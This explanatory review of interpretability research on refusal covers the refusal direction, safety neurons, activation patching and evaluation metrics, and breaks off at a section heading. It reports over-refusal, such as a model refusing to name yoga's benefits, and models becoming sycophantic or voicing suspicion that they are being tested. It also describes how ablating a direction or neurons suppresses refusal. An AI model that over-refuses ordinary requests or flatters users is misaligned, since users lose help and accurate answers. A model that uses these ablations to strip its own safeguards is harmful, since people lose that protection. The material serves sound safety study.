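# Safety neurons and attention slipping in language models: can safety behaviour be located and strengthened inside the network?

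## How models refuse, and how researchers test where refusal happens

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one word or word fragment at a time. Their developers train them to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, typically with a short apology or a sentence that starts "I cannot". People can get around this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Models also refuse harmless requests that only look dangerous, which researchers call over-refusal.

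Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by reverse-engineering the computation inside it. Those who study refusal ask whether a few identifiable parts of the network produce it and, if so, whether developers can strengthen those parts alone, so that the model refuses more of what it should and otherwise behaves as before. Finding the parts would not show that strengthening them works, because the parts that carry out a refusal may be a poor place to improve the model's judgement about what to refuse.

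### From a request to the first word of the reply

When a user types "Help me break into my neighbour's flat", software splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds a few marker tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. The reply starts right after the last marker, so whatever the network computes about the request has to reach that position to affect how the reply begins.

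Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical model, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and layers exchange information by adding to it and reading from it. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

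$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention term depends on all tokens up to $i$, while the MLP term depends only on token $i$. So only attention can move the information that the request contains "break into" from those words to the end of the prompt.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and add their results separately. Each head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, weighted by relevance. To compute the weights it derives a "query" vector $q_i$ from the current token and a "key" vector $k_j$ from every token it can look back to, and compares them. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the standard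 formula, which for a single pair of tokens comes to

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\big)},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. This operation, the softmax, makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to one.

A harmful phrase can lose attention simply because another token gains it, since a head's attention weights must sum to 1. If a head at the last position can attend to only three tokens, "break", "neighbour" and "help", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token that also scores 2 lowers the weight on "break" to 0.40, although its score hasn't changed.

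The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), comes after attention. It expands the residual stream into a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function, and projects the result back. In work on refusal, "neuron" usually means one entry of that longer list, just before the projection back, though the word can refer to a single entry of almost any vector in a network. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual meaning. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. Going by the proportions that the paper reports, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters has about 350,000 of these neurons.

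After the final layer, a matrix converts the last token's residual stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs again for the next one.

The first token of a reply often indicates whether a model is refusing. Gemma's refusals generally begin with "I", as in "I cannot", and Qwen's tend to begin with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this pattern to score refusal without generating any text. They added up the probabilities of the tokens that typically open a refusal and converted the total, $P$, to log-odds, $\log \frac{P}{1-P}$. The opening also affects the rest of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety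 training changes a model's token probabilities mostly over the first few tokens of the reply, and that even models without safety training give fewer harmful answers when their reply is made to start with a refusal phrase. Continuing a refusal is an ordinary pattern in language, so a model can learn it before any safety training.

### How training produces refusal

A model fresh from pretraining has learned to predict text and little else. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then shows it example requests $x$ with good replies $y$ and minimises

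$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

which means that it raises the probability $\pi_\theta$ of each token of the good reply, given the request and the reply so far. If some of the requests are harmful and their "good replies" are refusals, the model learns to refuse. It does not take many. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, puts the share of refusal examples that often suffices at around 5%, enough for safe replies to roughly 95% of toxic prompts.

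Preference training usually comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, and the language model learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

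*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) used preference pairs in which a refusal is preferred to an unsafe answer for harmful prompts, and a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal for benign ones. The researchers applied SFT and then DPO to Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it in 60 languages on variants of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Compliance fell from 10.3% to 3.0% after SFT and to 1.4% after DPO. Over-refusal rose from 10.3% to 13.4% after SFT, then fell to 6.3% after DPO. However, *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) found that DPO shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal without consistently improving it. The mix of pairs may explain some of the difference, since 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus taught the model *not* to refuse. The wording of the refusals also matters. The *Index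 SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that refusals written by people inflated its model's refusal rate, while refusals the model had written itself did not.

Some developers have moved away from flat refusals. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI used refusal training for o3 but trained GPT-5 Thinking to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, an approach called "safe completions". Experiments that look for refusal inside the network mostly use open-weight models that give flat refusals.

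None of these training objectives specifies where in the network the new behaviour should go. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight, so refusal might depend on a few attention heads or on small changes spread across the whole network. Researchers can find out which only by experiment.

### Switching parts off and swapping their activity

The simplest experiment is ablation, in which researchers switch off a component and see what changes. They do this by replacing its activation with zeros or with its average over many prompts. The average is a little more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. With either method, a change in refusals doesn't show that the component is specific to refusal, because removing a component that handles grammar will also disturb them.

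Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Help me break into my neighbour's flat" and "Help me move into my neighbour's flat". They run the model on one prompt and save its activations, then run it on the other with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and look at how the reply changes. They repeat this for every component of interest. Because the prompts share their grammar and most of their words, a change in the reply suggests that the replaced component deals with the difference between breaking in and moving in.

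Researchers can also copy activations from one model into another. Chen and colleagues copied neuron activations from a safety-trained model into its less safe predecessor, again at every new token, so that they could judge the whole reply instead of only its first word.

The direction of copying determines what a result means. Copying from the harmful run into the harmless one tests whether a component can cause a refusal. Copying the other way tests whether refusal survives without the component's normal activity. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests are not symmetric, and a component can be sufficient to cause refusal without being necessary for it, or the reverse.

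### Four things that "located" can mean

When a paper reports that it has located refusal, it may be making any of four claims.

Parts are necessary if the behaviour disappears without them. They are sufficient if changing or keeping only those parts can produce it. They are specific if random parts at the same depth do not have the same effect. Depth has to match because layers differ in how strongly they affect the output. Chen and colleagues ran this control by drawing the same number of random neurons from each layer as in their chosen set, and found no effect on safety. Parts are unique if no other set would do. Uniqueness is the hardest to show, and papers often imply it just by using the word "the", as in "the refusal circuit".

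An invented example shows how much these claims can differ. A tiny model has two heads, A and B, that each add 1 to a running total in response to a harmful request. A neuron, C, becomes active once the total reaches 1 and pushes the model to begin its reply with "I cannot".

| Experiment | What the toy model does |
|---|---|
| Harmful request, A switched off | Refuses, because B still responds |
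| Harmful request, B switched off | Refuses, because A still responds |
| Harmful request, A and B switched off | Complies |
| Harmful request, C switched off | Complies |
| Harmless request, A's activity copied in from a harmful run | Refuses |
| Harmless request, B's activity copied in from a harmful run | Refuses |
| Harmless request, a random head's activity copied in | Complies |

Head A is sufficient and specific, but neither necessary nor unique. One team could find A and another could find B, and both could truthfully report that their head restores refusal while random heads do not, even though their findings share no component. Neuron C is necessary and sufficient, but it does not encode what is harmful. Lowering its threshold would make the toy model refuse everything, so trying to strengthen safety at C would cause over-refusal.

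Real networks contain such spares. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" that take over when researchers disable the head that normally does the job. In one case they cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Disabling one component at a time can therefore make an important component look minor. Networks can also have the opposite arrangement, in which two parts work only together. Disabling either part then breaks the behaviour, but copying in only one has no effect.

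Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their running example and are stricter still. They argue that if changing activations changes refusal, this supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that anyone has found *the* mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks. Strictly, they add, "necessary" is a claim about what would have happened on a particular prompt, and averages over many prompts do not establish that. Studies of refusal generally use the word in the looser, averaged sense. The team reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supports. They attribute this mainly to the field's unsettled vocabulary, and as a practical step they endorse patching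 in both directions.

### The refusal direction

The best-known result of this kind concerns a direction in the residual stream, and no individual neuron or head. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream at the marker tokens after the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

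$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the residual stream at position $i$ and layer $l$ when the model reads prompt $t$. The calculation gives one candidate direction for each layer and marker position. For each model, the researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while hardly changing the response to harmless ones. The chosen directions came from layers between about a quarter and three quarters of the way up the network.

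Removing this one direction from the residual stream suppressed refusal on 100 new harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction had little effect on general ability. In the largest model of each family, it changed scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test that asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the same models.

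So the direction was close to necessary and sufficient for refusal on the prompts tested. It was less necessary when Llama 2 7B had its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). With the direction removed, the model complied with only 22.6% of HarmBench requests when it had the system prompt, against 79.9% without it. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and leave open whether the direction represents refusal, harm, danger or something with no simple name. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) report finding more than one such direction.

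The result is strong evidence that refusal depends on a simple signal, but it does not show which components produce that signal, or how many. The residual stream is a sum, and any head or neuron in any earlier layer may have contributed to it. The intervention also removed the direction at all layers and all token positions at once. Identifying the neurons, heads and circuits involved requires other methods.

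### What a precise safety edit must show

Suppose researchers do find the parts and train only those. The first thing to measure is harmful compliance, usually as the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. On its own this number is close to useless, because a model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B complied with 0.4% of translated HarmBench requests and refused 31.8% of harmless prompts built on the same templates. Qwen3.5-27B had the same 0.4% and refused 3.5%. (Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so the over-refusal figures are probably somewhat high.)

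The second measure is therefore over-refusal, which crude interventions tend to increase. Joad and colleagues amplified 11 refusal-related directions, and each one increased refusals of benign prompts as well as harmful ones.

The third is general ability, which most studies measure with exam-style benchmarks. Small tests can miss real losses. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used 200 MMLU questions. If a model gets 60% of them right, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so a loss of three points would be too small to detect.

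Nguyen and colleagues trained the same base models with several methods, and their figures for Gemma-2-9B show how much the assessment of a method can depend on the test. StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak consist of harmful requests, and all of those in WildJailbreak are adversarial in style. XSTest consists of harmless prompts that look harmful. "SFT with reasoning" means training on written-out reasons for each safety decision, and ORPO is a preference method related to DPO.

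| Gemma-2-9B version | Compliance, StrongREJECT | Compliance, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

SFT with reasoning still let through more than a third of the requests on WildJailbreak, although it looks like an improvement with almost no drawbacks on StrongREJECT and XSTest alone. ORPO stopped nearly all of the WildJailbreak requests but refused almost a third of the harmless prompts.

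The scoring also adds noise. Counting phrases such as "I'm sorry" mislabels replies that apologise and then help as refusals, so most studies ask another model to judge. When Neuwinger and colleagues repeated their scoring with different judges, the judges agreed closely on over-refusal (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only moderately on harmful compliance (0.40 and 0.46). Differences of a few points between papers that used different judges therefore mean little.

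Good scores on all three measures don't show that location mattered unless the edit also outperforms both training the whole model on the same data and training an equal number of randomly chosen parts at the same depths. If training the random parts works just as well, the benefit came from changing few weights rather than from choosing which ones to change.

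## Safety neurons: how they are defined and found

Strengthening only the neurons behind safe behaviour requires a rule for picking them, and researchers' rules compare different things. Chen and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training and pick the neurons whose activity changed most. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, show one finished model a harmful prompt and a slightly altered copy. They pick the neurons that react to the alteration and also push the first word of the reply towards or away from a refusal. Chen and colleagues pick about 20,000 neurons per model, while Liu and colleagues pick 50.

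Other papers use different criteria to identify safety neurons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, look for neurons that are consistently crucial when a model handles harmful requests. *Who Transfers Safety?* looks for a small set of neurons that regulates safety across many languages.

### Comparing a model before and after safety training

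Chen and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, and added the smaller Qwen2.5-3B in an October 2025 revision. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary conversations, which produced an SFT model with weak safety behaviour. They then applied DPO with HH-Harmless, a dataset of human judgements about which of two replies is more harmful, which produced a safer DPO model.

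To score the neurons, they had the SFT model answer 200 prompts and then ran both models on the same text, prompt and reply together. Each neuron $i$ therefore has two activations at every reply token $t$, one per model. Its change score is the root mean square of the difference over all $T$ reply tokens (about 40,000 in their experiments):

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(a_i^{\mathrm{SFT}}(t) - a_i^{\mathrm{DPO}}(t)\Big)^2}.$$

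Suppose there is only one reply, three tokens long, and a neuron's activations are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 in the SFT model and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 in the DPO model. The differences are −0.3, 0.4 and 0, their squares sum to 0.25, and the score is $\sqrt{0.25/3} \approx 0.29$. A plain average of the differences would be only 0.03, because the rise and the fall nearly cancel. In a real model, 0.29 would be a very high score. Only 876 of Llama 2's neurons scored above 0.1, and the cut-off for the top 20,000 was around 0.035 in all three of the original models.

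A high score shows that training changed a neuron's activity, but the neuron might affect nothing more than punctuation. So Chen and colleagues tested the top-scoring neurons with a procedure they call dynamic activation patching:

1. Run the DPO model on the prompt and save the activations of the selected neurons.
2. Run the SFT model on the same prompt, overwrite those neurons with the saved values, and let everything else compute as usual.
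3. Add the token that this hybrid predicts to the text.
4. Return to step 1 with the longer text, until the reply is complete.

A separate "cost model" then grades the finished reply for harm. In one of their examples, a refusal to help steal an ambulance got a cost of −19.6, while a list of pranks to play on a senile person got 23.4. If $F$ is the average cost, the causal effect of the selected neurons is the share of the safety gain that they restore:

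$$C = \frac{F_{\mathrm{patched}} - F_{\mathrm{SFT}}}{F_{\mathrm{DPO}} - F_{\mathrm{SFT}}}.$$

If the SFT model averaged −6, the DPO model −12 and the hybrid −11, the neurons would have restored about 83% of the gain. The procedure can test neurons, but it isn't a practical way to make a model safe because it needs a finished safe model running alongside the unsafe one.

The paper's headline result is that patching around 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% (Gemma) and 5.7% (Llama 2) of the total, restores over 90% of the safety gain. The detailed figures are less uniform. Papernotes' *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, a summary of the revised version, gives these causal effects on four sets of harmful prompts:

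| Model that receives the activations | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 56% | 65% | 63% | 78% |
| Llama 2, SFT | 101% | 101% | 76% | 73% |
| Mistral, base | 71% | 63% | 134% | 103% |
| Mistral, SFT | 90% | 80% | 74% | 75% |
| Gemma, SFT | 96% | 84% | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5, SFT | 83% | 81% | 68% | 83% |

A figure above 100% means the hybrid scored as safer than the DPO model. Only 6 of the 24 figures reach 90%, and the median is about 80%. That is still a lot for 5% of the neurons, especially since Chen and colleagues chose them using prompts from HH-Harmless, not from any of these four sets. General ability hardly changed.

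The controls are good. Random neurons failed to restore safety, and the effect dropped off quickly when 20,000 neurons were taken from further down the ranking, so the change score does track influence. Neurons picked by two other selection methods also restored little. When the training was repeated with five random seeds, the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by more than 95%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but all five runs used the same data and training method, so the overlap does not show that the set is unique. The copying went only from the safer model into the less safe one, so the experiment tests whether these neurons are sufficient to restore safety and gives little evidence about whether they are necessary.

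The results also depend on where researchers measure activity. Chen and colleagues tried picking neurons by their activity at the last prompt token, before the reply begins. On HarmBench, the patched Llama 2 base model then had an average cost score of 4.51, on the harmful side of zero, compared with −4.73 with neurons picked from the reply. The choice made almost no difference for the SFT model on that benchmark. One possible reason is that the SFT model has already learned to refuse and needs steering only at the start of its reply, while the base model needs it throughout.

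None of this explains what the neurons do. When Chen and colleagues checked which words the top neurons in Llama 2 promote, they found conjunctions, closing brackets and words about food, which have no apparent connection with safety. The neurons are spread across many layers, mostly deep ones in Llama 2 and Mistral but mainly the initial and final ones in Gemma.

### Helpfulness uses many of the same neurons

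Safety training often makes models less helpful, which researchers call the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues think that safety and helpfulness compete for the same neurons. They repeated their procedure with seven preference datasets covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction, and compared the resulting neuron rankings. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were nearly the same, with a correlation above 0.95 according to Papernotes, and both correlated much less with the rankings for the other goals.

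About 15,000 neurons appeared in both the safety set and the helpfulness set. If each set had the usual 20,000, the overlap (shared neurons divided by all distinct neurons in the two sets) is 0.6. Two random sets of that size in Llama 2 would share only about 1,100 neurons, an overlap of 0.03.

Chen and colleagues then patched just the shared neurons. Copying activations from a helpfulness-trained Llama 2 into the safety-trained one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 and its cost score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction lowered the cost score by 12.9 and the helpfulness score by 3.5. They conclude that the two goals need different activity from the same neurons, and the experiment supports this, since changing only these neurons moved both scores.

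However, the size of the tax varied. In Mistral, the safety activations lowered the cost score by 11.9 and helpfulness by only 1.1, while the helpfulness activations raised helpfulness by 7.3 and the cost score by 7.4. If the neurons forced a strict trade-off between safety and helpfulness, the ratio of the two changes should have been similar in both cases. So there may be settings of these neurons that make a model much safer and almost as helpful, which training could aim for.

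### Predicting an unsafe reply before it starts

Chen and colleagues also used the neurons to predict whether a reply would be harmful. They trained a simple classifier on activations at the last prompt token, so that software could block a harmful reply before the model wrote anything. The classifier used 1,500 safety neurons from Llama 2 and was trained on data from BeaverTails. It was right 79.4% of the time on four other prompt sets, a figure given as 76.2% in the revised version of the paper.

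Random neurons did almost as well. In the original experiment, 1,500 of them from the same layers gave 78.8%. With only 150 neurons, the gap was somewhat wider, at 77.8% against 75.0%. Information about whether a reply will be harmful seems to be nearly everywhere in the network, so a successful classifier is weak evidence that its inputs have any special role in safety. The patching results are much better evidence because random neurons clearly failed in that test.

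### How much the training method decided in advance

The biggest problem with the result is how Chen and colleagues trained their models. They used (IA)³, a form of fine-tuning that multiplies activations by learned numbers and leaves the original weights frozen. They applied it only to the MLP layers, not to the attention heads. It learns one multiplier per MLP neuron, so training adjusted the equivalent of about 0.005% of the parameters.

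The whole safety gain therefore had to pass through MLP neurons. Copying every neuron's activation from the DPO model into the SFT model would reproduce the DPO model exactly, for a causal effect of 100%, whatever the data. The experiment shows that when the gain has to pass through MLP neurons, about a twentieth of them carry most of it. It can't show that safety training naturally acts on MLP neurons.

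The method may also have influenced which neurons ranked highest. If safety training multiplies a neuron's activation $a_i$ by $s_i$, and we ignore changes in earlier layers, the activation changes by $(s_i - 1)\,a_i$. The change score is then roughly $|s_i - 1|$ times the neuron's usual level of activity, so a neuron that is always very active can get a high score from a small adjustment. This could explain some of the overlap between safety and helpfulness, but not all of it, because the same method gave a different ranking for the reasoning datasets. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what full fine-tuning would do to their safety neurons.

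Work on toxic language suggests that much smaller sets of neurons miss most of the effect. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined 256 "toxic neurons" per model, chosen because the vectors they add to the residual stream resemble a direction for toxicity. Setting these neurons to their values after DPO reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. The published version, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), attributes the fall to small shifts across all MLP neurons, which it sorts into four groups. Toxicity is narrower than safety, but the contrast makes 5% look less sparse, since 20,000 neurons are far too many to inspect one by one.

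### Comparing a harmful prompt with an altered copy

Perturbation probing needs no second model. Liu and colleagues first calculate a number, the logit gap $F$, that indicates whether the model is about to refuse. It is the model's average score for a few tokens that open refusals, such as "I" and "Sorry", minus its average score for tokens that open compliant replies, such as "Sure" and "Here". In tests on three model families, the gap was positive when the model refused and negative when it complied on 94% to 100% of harmful prompts.

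Because the model computes token scores from the final residual stream with a single matrix, $F$ measures how far the residual stream points in a particular direction $d$. If $w_n$ is the fixed vector that MLP neuron $n$ adds when it is active, the neuron's coupling to refusal is $c_n = d \cdot w_n$, which depends only on the weights. The researchers then run the model on a harmful prompt and on a version with a small alteration, and multiply the coupling by the change in activation:

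$$I_n = c_n \times \big(a_n^{\mathrm{altered}} - a_n^{\mathrm{original}}\big).$$

They call this the neuron's signed importance. Four invented neurons show how it works:

| Neuron | Coupling $c_n$ | Activation, original prompt | Activation, altered prompt | Signed importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 × (−2) = −1.0 |
| B | −0.4 | −3 | −1 | −0.4 × 2 = −0.8 |
| C | 0.01 | 9 | 1 | 0.01 × (−8) = −0.08 |
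| D | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 |

Neurons A and B rank highest. Neuron B's coupling and activation are both negative, so it pushes towards refusal on the original prompt, and the alteration weakens that push. Neurons C and D rank lower because C reacts most strongly to the alteration but has almost no influence on the first word, while D has plenty of influence but doesn't react.

The change score would rank these neurons differently because it does not measure what a neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron like C would score very highly if safety training had changed its activity that much. Signed importance covers only the start of the reply and does not measure what training changed. A neuron that keeps a reply safe from the tenth word onwards could therefore be near the top of Chen and colleagues' ranking but absent from the signed importance ranking.

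Despite its name, the final score has no sign, because Liu and colleagues combine the results from several prompts with a root mean square, which is never negative. They rank neurons by this score. Only the coupling keeps a sign, which they then use to sort the chosen neurons into two groups.

The method needs little compute. Ranking the neurons takes two runs of the model per prompt, and the tests that follow take about 150 more. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the whole process takes under ten minutes on one GPU.

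### Fifty neurons that reword a refusal

Liu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-4B with 16 harmful prompts and kept the top 50 of its 350,208 neurons, all in the last fifth of the network. Ablating them reduced the logit gap by 64%, and by 57% on 200 HarmBench requests not used to select them. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by 0.2%. Copying the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones reproduced 89.5% of the gap and made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested. The neurons are therefore specific, sufficient and largely necessary for the gap.

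The researchers got a different result when they read whole replies. They ablated the 50 neurons and gave the model 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. The form of the reply changed in 80% of cases, but the model complied only three times, each time with a disclaimer. In 296 cases it dropped its usual "I'm unable to assist with that request" and warned the user instead, for example that hacking into someone's computer is illegal and unethical. The warnings persisted even when they ablated 500 neurons. They conclude that the 50 neurons control superficial refusal wording, and that the model has a more robust underlying tendency to warn about harm, which it learned in pretraining.

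A safety neuron is usually required to have a measured causal effect on how safely the model responds, but the logit gap measures only how the response begins. Judging by the three compliant replies, the 50 neurons hardly qualify. For 7 of 17 suicide-related prompts, ablating them even improved the response, from an ambiguous reply to a clear refusal.

But the figure of 3 in 520 probably understates the neurons' effect. Another 96 replies (18%) fell into an "unclear" category, and some of these began to produce what the user had asked for, such as the opening of an article that denies climate change. If all 96 counted as compliance, the rate would be 19%. The paper also reports that in a separate test on the original 16 prompts, ablating the top 50 neurons changed 12 of 14 refusals to compliance. That result is hard to reconcile with 3 in 520, but the smaller test looked at only the first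 60 tokens and may have counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance.

Different tokens of a refusal also seem to depend on different neurons. When Liu and colleagues repeated the selection on Llama-3.1-8B for each of the first four tokens of the refusal, the sets had one to five neurons in common out of 50. Ablating the first token's set produced no compliant replies to 16 prompts, while ablating a later token's set produced 14. Selecting neurons based on the first token alone can therefore miss neurons that matter more.

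Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, used a direct method to separate neurons that respond to a prompt's wording from those that affect the decision to refuse. They studied ten models that accept both images and text, and they use "neuron" more broadly, for single entries in several parts of an MLP layer and in the output of an attention layer. They first looked for neurons whose activity differed between harmful prompts that a model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They then replaced each candidate's activation with its average on safe requests, and kept the candidate if refusals fell unusually far compared with 300 control neurons. After disabling these neurons, they searched again for backups. Three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the total per model ranged from 48 to 130.

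To see what these neurons control, Li and colleagues counted refusals in two ways, by matching typical phrases and by using another model as judge. If ablation removes only the phrases, the phrase-matched count should fall much further than the judged count. This happened in Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking on 200 questions from the Do-Not-Answer benchmark, where phrase-matched refusals fell by 35 percentage points and judged refusals by 7.5. In Qwen3-VL-2B, they fell by 22.5 and 21 points, so the neurons affected the decision to refuse.

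Whether the same neurons seem to control the wording of a refusal or the decision to refuse can depend on the prompts. In Gemma-4-31B, judged refusals fell only 9% as much as phrase-matched ones on Do-Not-Answer, which suggests the neurons control wording, but 97% as much on another set of harmful requests, which suggests they control the decision.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found something similar when it removed components of the refusal direction from Gemma-2-9B. In one experiment, formal refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 75%, but more than half of the lost refusals became deflections, in which the model changed the subject or reframed the request without openly refusing.

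It seems best to call the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B refusal-wording neurons, and to reserve "safety neuron" for cases where a judge rating the whole reply finds a change in harm. In training, strengthening refusal-wording neurons could raise the refusal rate on a benchmark that counts phrases while the model still gives nearly as much harmful information. Wording still matters for safety because a reply that opens with a refusal is less likely to turn harmful later, and the unclear replies suggest what can happen without that opening.

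### Qwen, Llama and Gemma differ

Liu and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment on other models. Ablating 50 neurons reduced the logit gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B (remeasured for this comparison), by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma 4. They describe Qwen's refusal signal as concentrated in a few MLP neurons and Llama's as more spread out. They think an extra rescaling step after each layer shields the signal in Gemma 2.

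They also propose a quick way to predict how well ablation will work. They divide the last layer's contribution to the gap by the contribution already in the residual stream before that layer. Across 13 models, this ratio explained 81% of the variation in ablation's effectiveness. It is less reliable for individual models. Llama-3.2-3B had a ratio of 0.62 and Gemma-3-4B had one of 0.20, yet ablation had the same effect on both.

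Some of these differences may come from the method rather than the models. On Llama-3.2-3B, a standard gradient-based technique found 50 neurons whose ablation reduced the gap by 49%, compared with 34% for perturbation probing. Part of Llama's apparent resistance therefore came from picking the wrong neurons. In Gemma, the rescaling step makes the simple coupling formula inaccurate, so Liu and colleagues had to replace it with a corrected version.

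The finding that Gemma 4 has no safety neurons looks especially doubtful as a general claim. Li and colleagues found 123 neurons in Gemma-4-31B whose ablation lowered the judged refusal rate for direct harmful requests by 27 percentage points. They may have succeeded because they defined a neuron more broadly. When one search finds no safety neurons in a model, a different search may still find some.

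Pushing the whole residual stream in a refusal direction produces yet another ranking of the model families. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), this increased refusals most in Llama, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma. Llama's strong response here and its weak response to losing 50 neurons fit the idea that its refusal signal is spread across many components, whose outputs add up in the residual stream.

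### When one neuron has two jobs

Liu and colleagues also used their method on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users who are wrong. They put 30 factual questions to Qwen3.5-2B and challenged each correct answer with a wrong one. The model accepted the wrong answer 36.7% of the time before they ablated 20 neurons and 0% of the time afterwards.

The same neurons also help the model correct other people's mistakes, so the repair is less precise than it looks. On 200 TruthfulQA prompts that contained a false claim, the model corrected the user 51.5% of the time before ablation and never did so after 10 of the neurons were ablated. Liu and colleagues suggest that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever has just been said, which is useful when the user starts with a false claim but harmful when the user disputes a right answer.

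Doubling the activity of the 10 neurons raised the correction rate from 52% to 88%, and from 49% to 63% in Qwen3-4B. A fivefold increase made the text incoherent. The doubling tests all used prompts that contained a false claim. If the second-guessing explanation is right, doubling might also make the model abandon correct answers more often, which these tests would not detect.

Refusal can share neurons with seemingly unrelated behaviour. Reasoning models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) identified neurons that support such statements. Intervening on these neurons also reduced refusals in the model QwQ-32B, even on questions where it had never mentioned a test. A search for neurons with a causal effect on refusal could therefore identify them as safety neurons,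 and strengthening them might make the model talk more about being tested.

### Where ordinary training makes its changes

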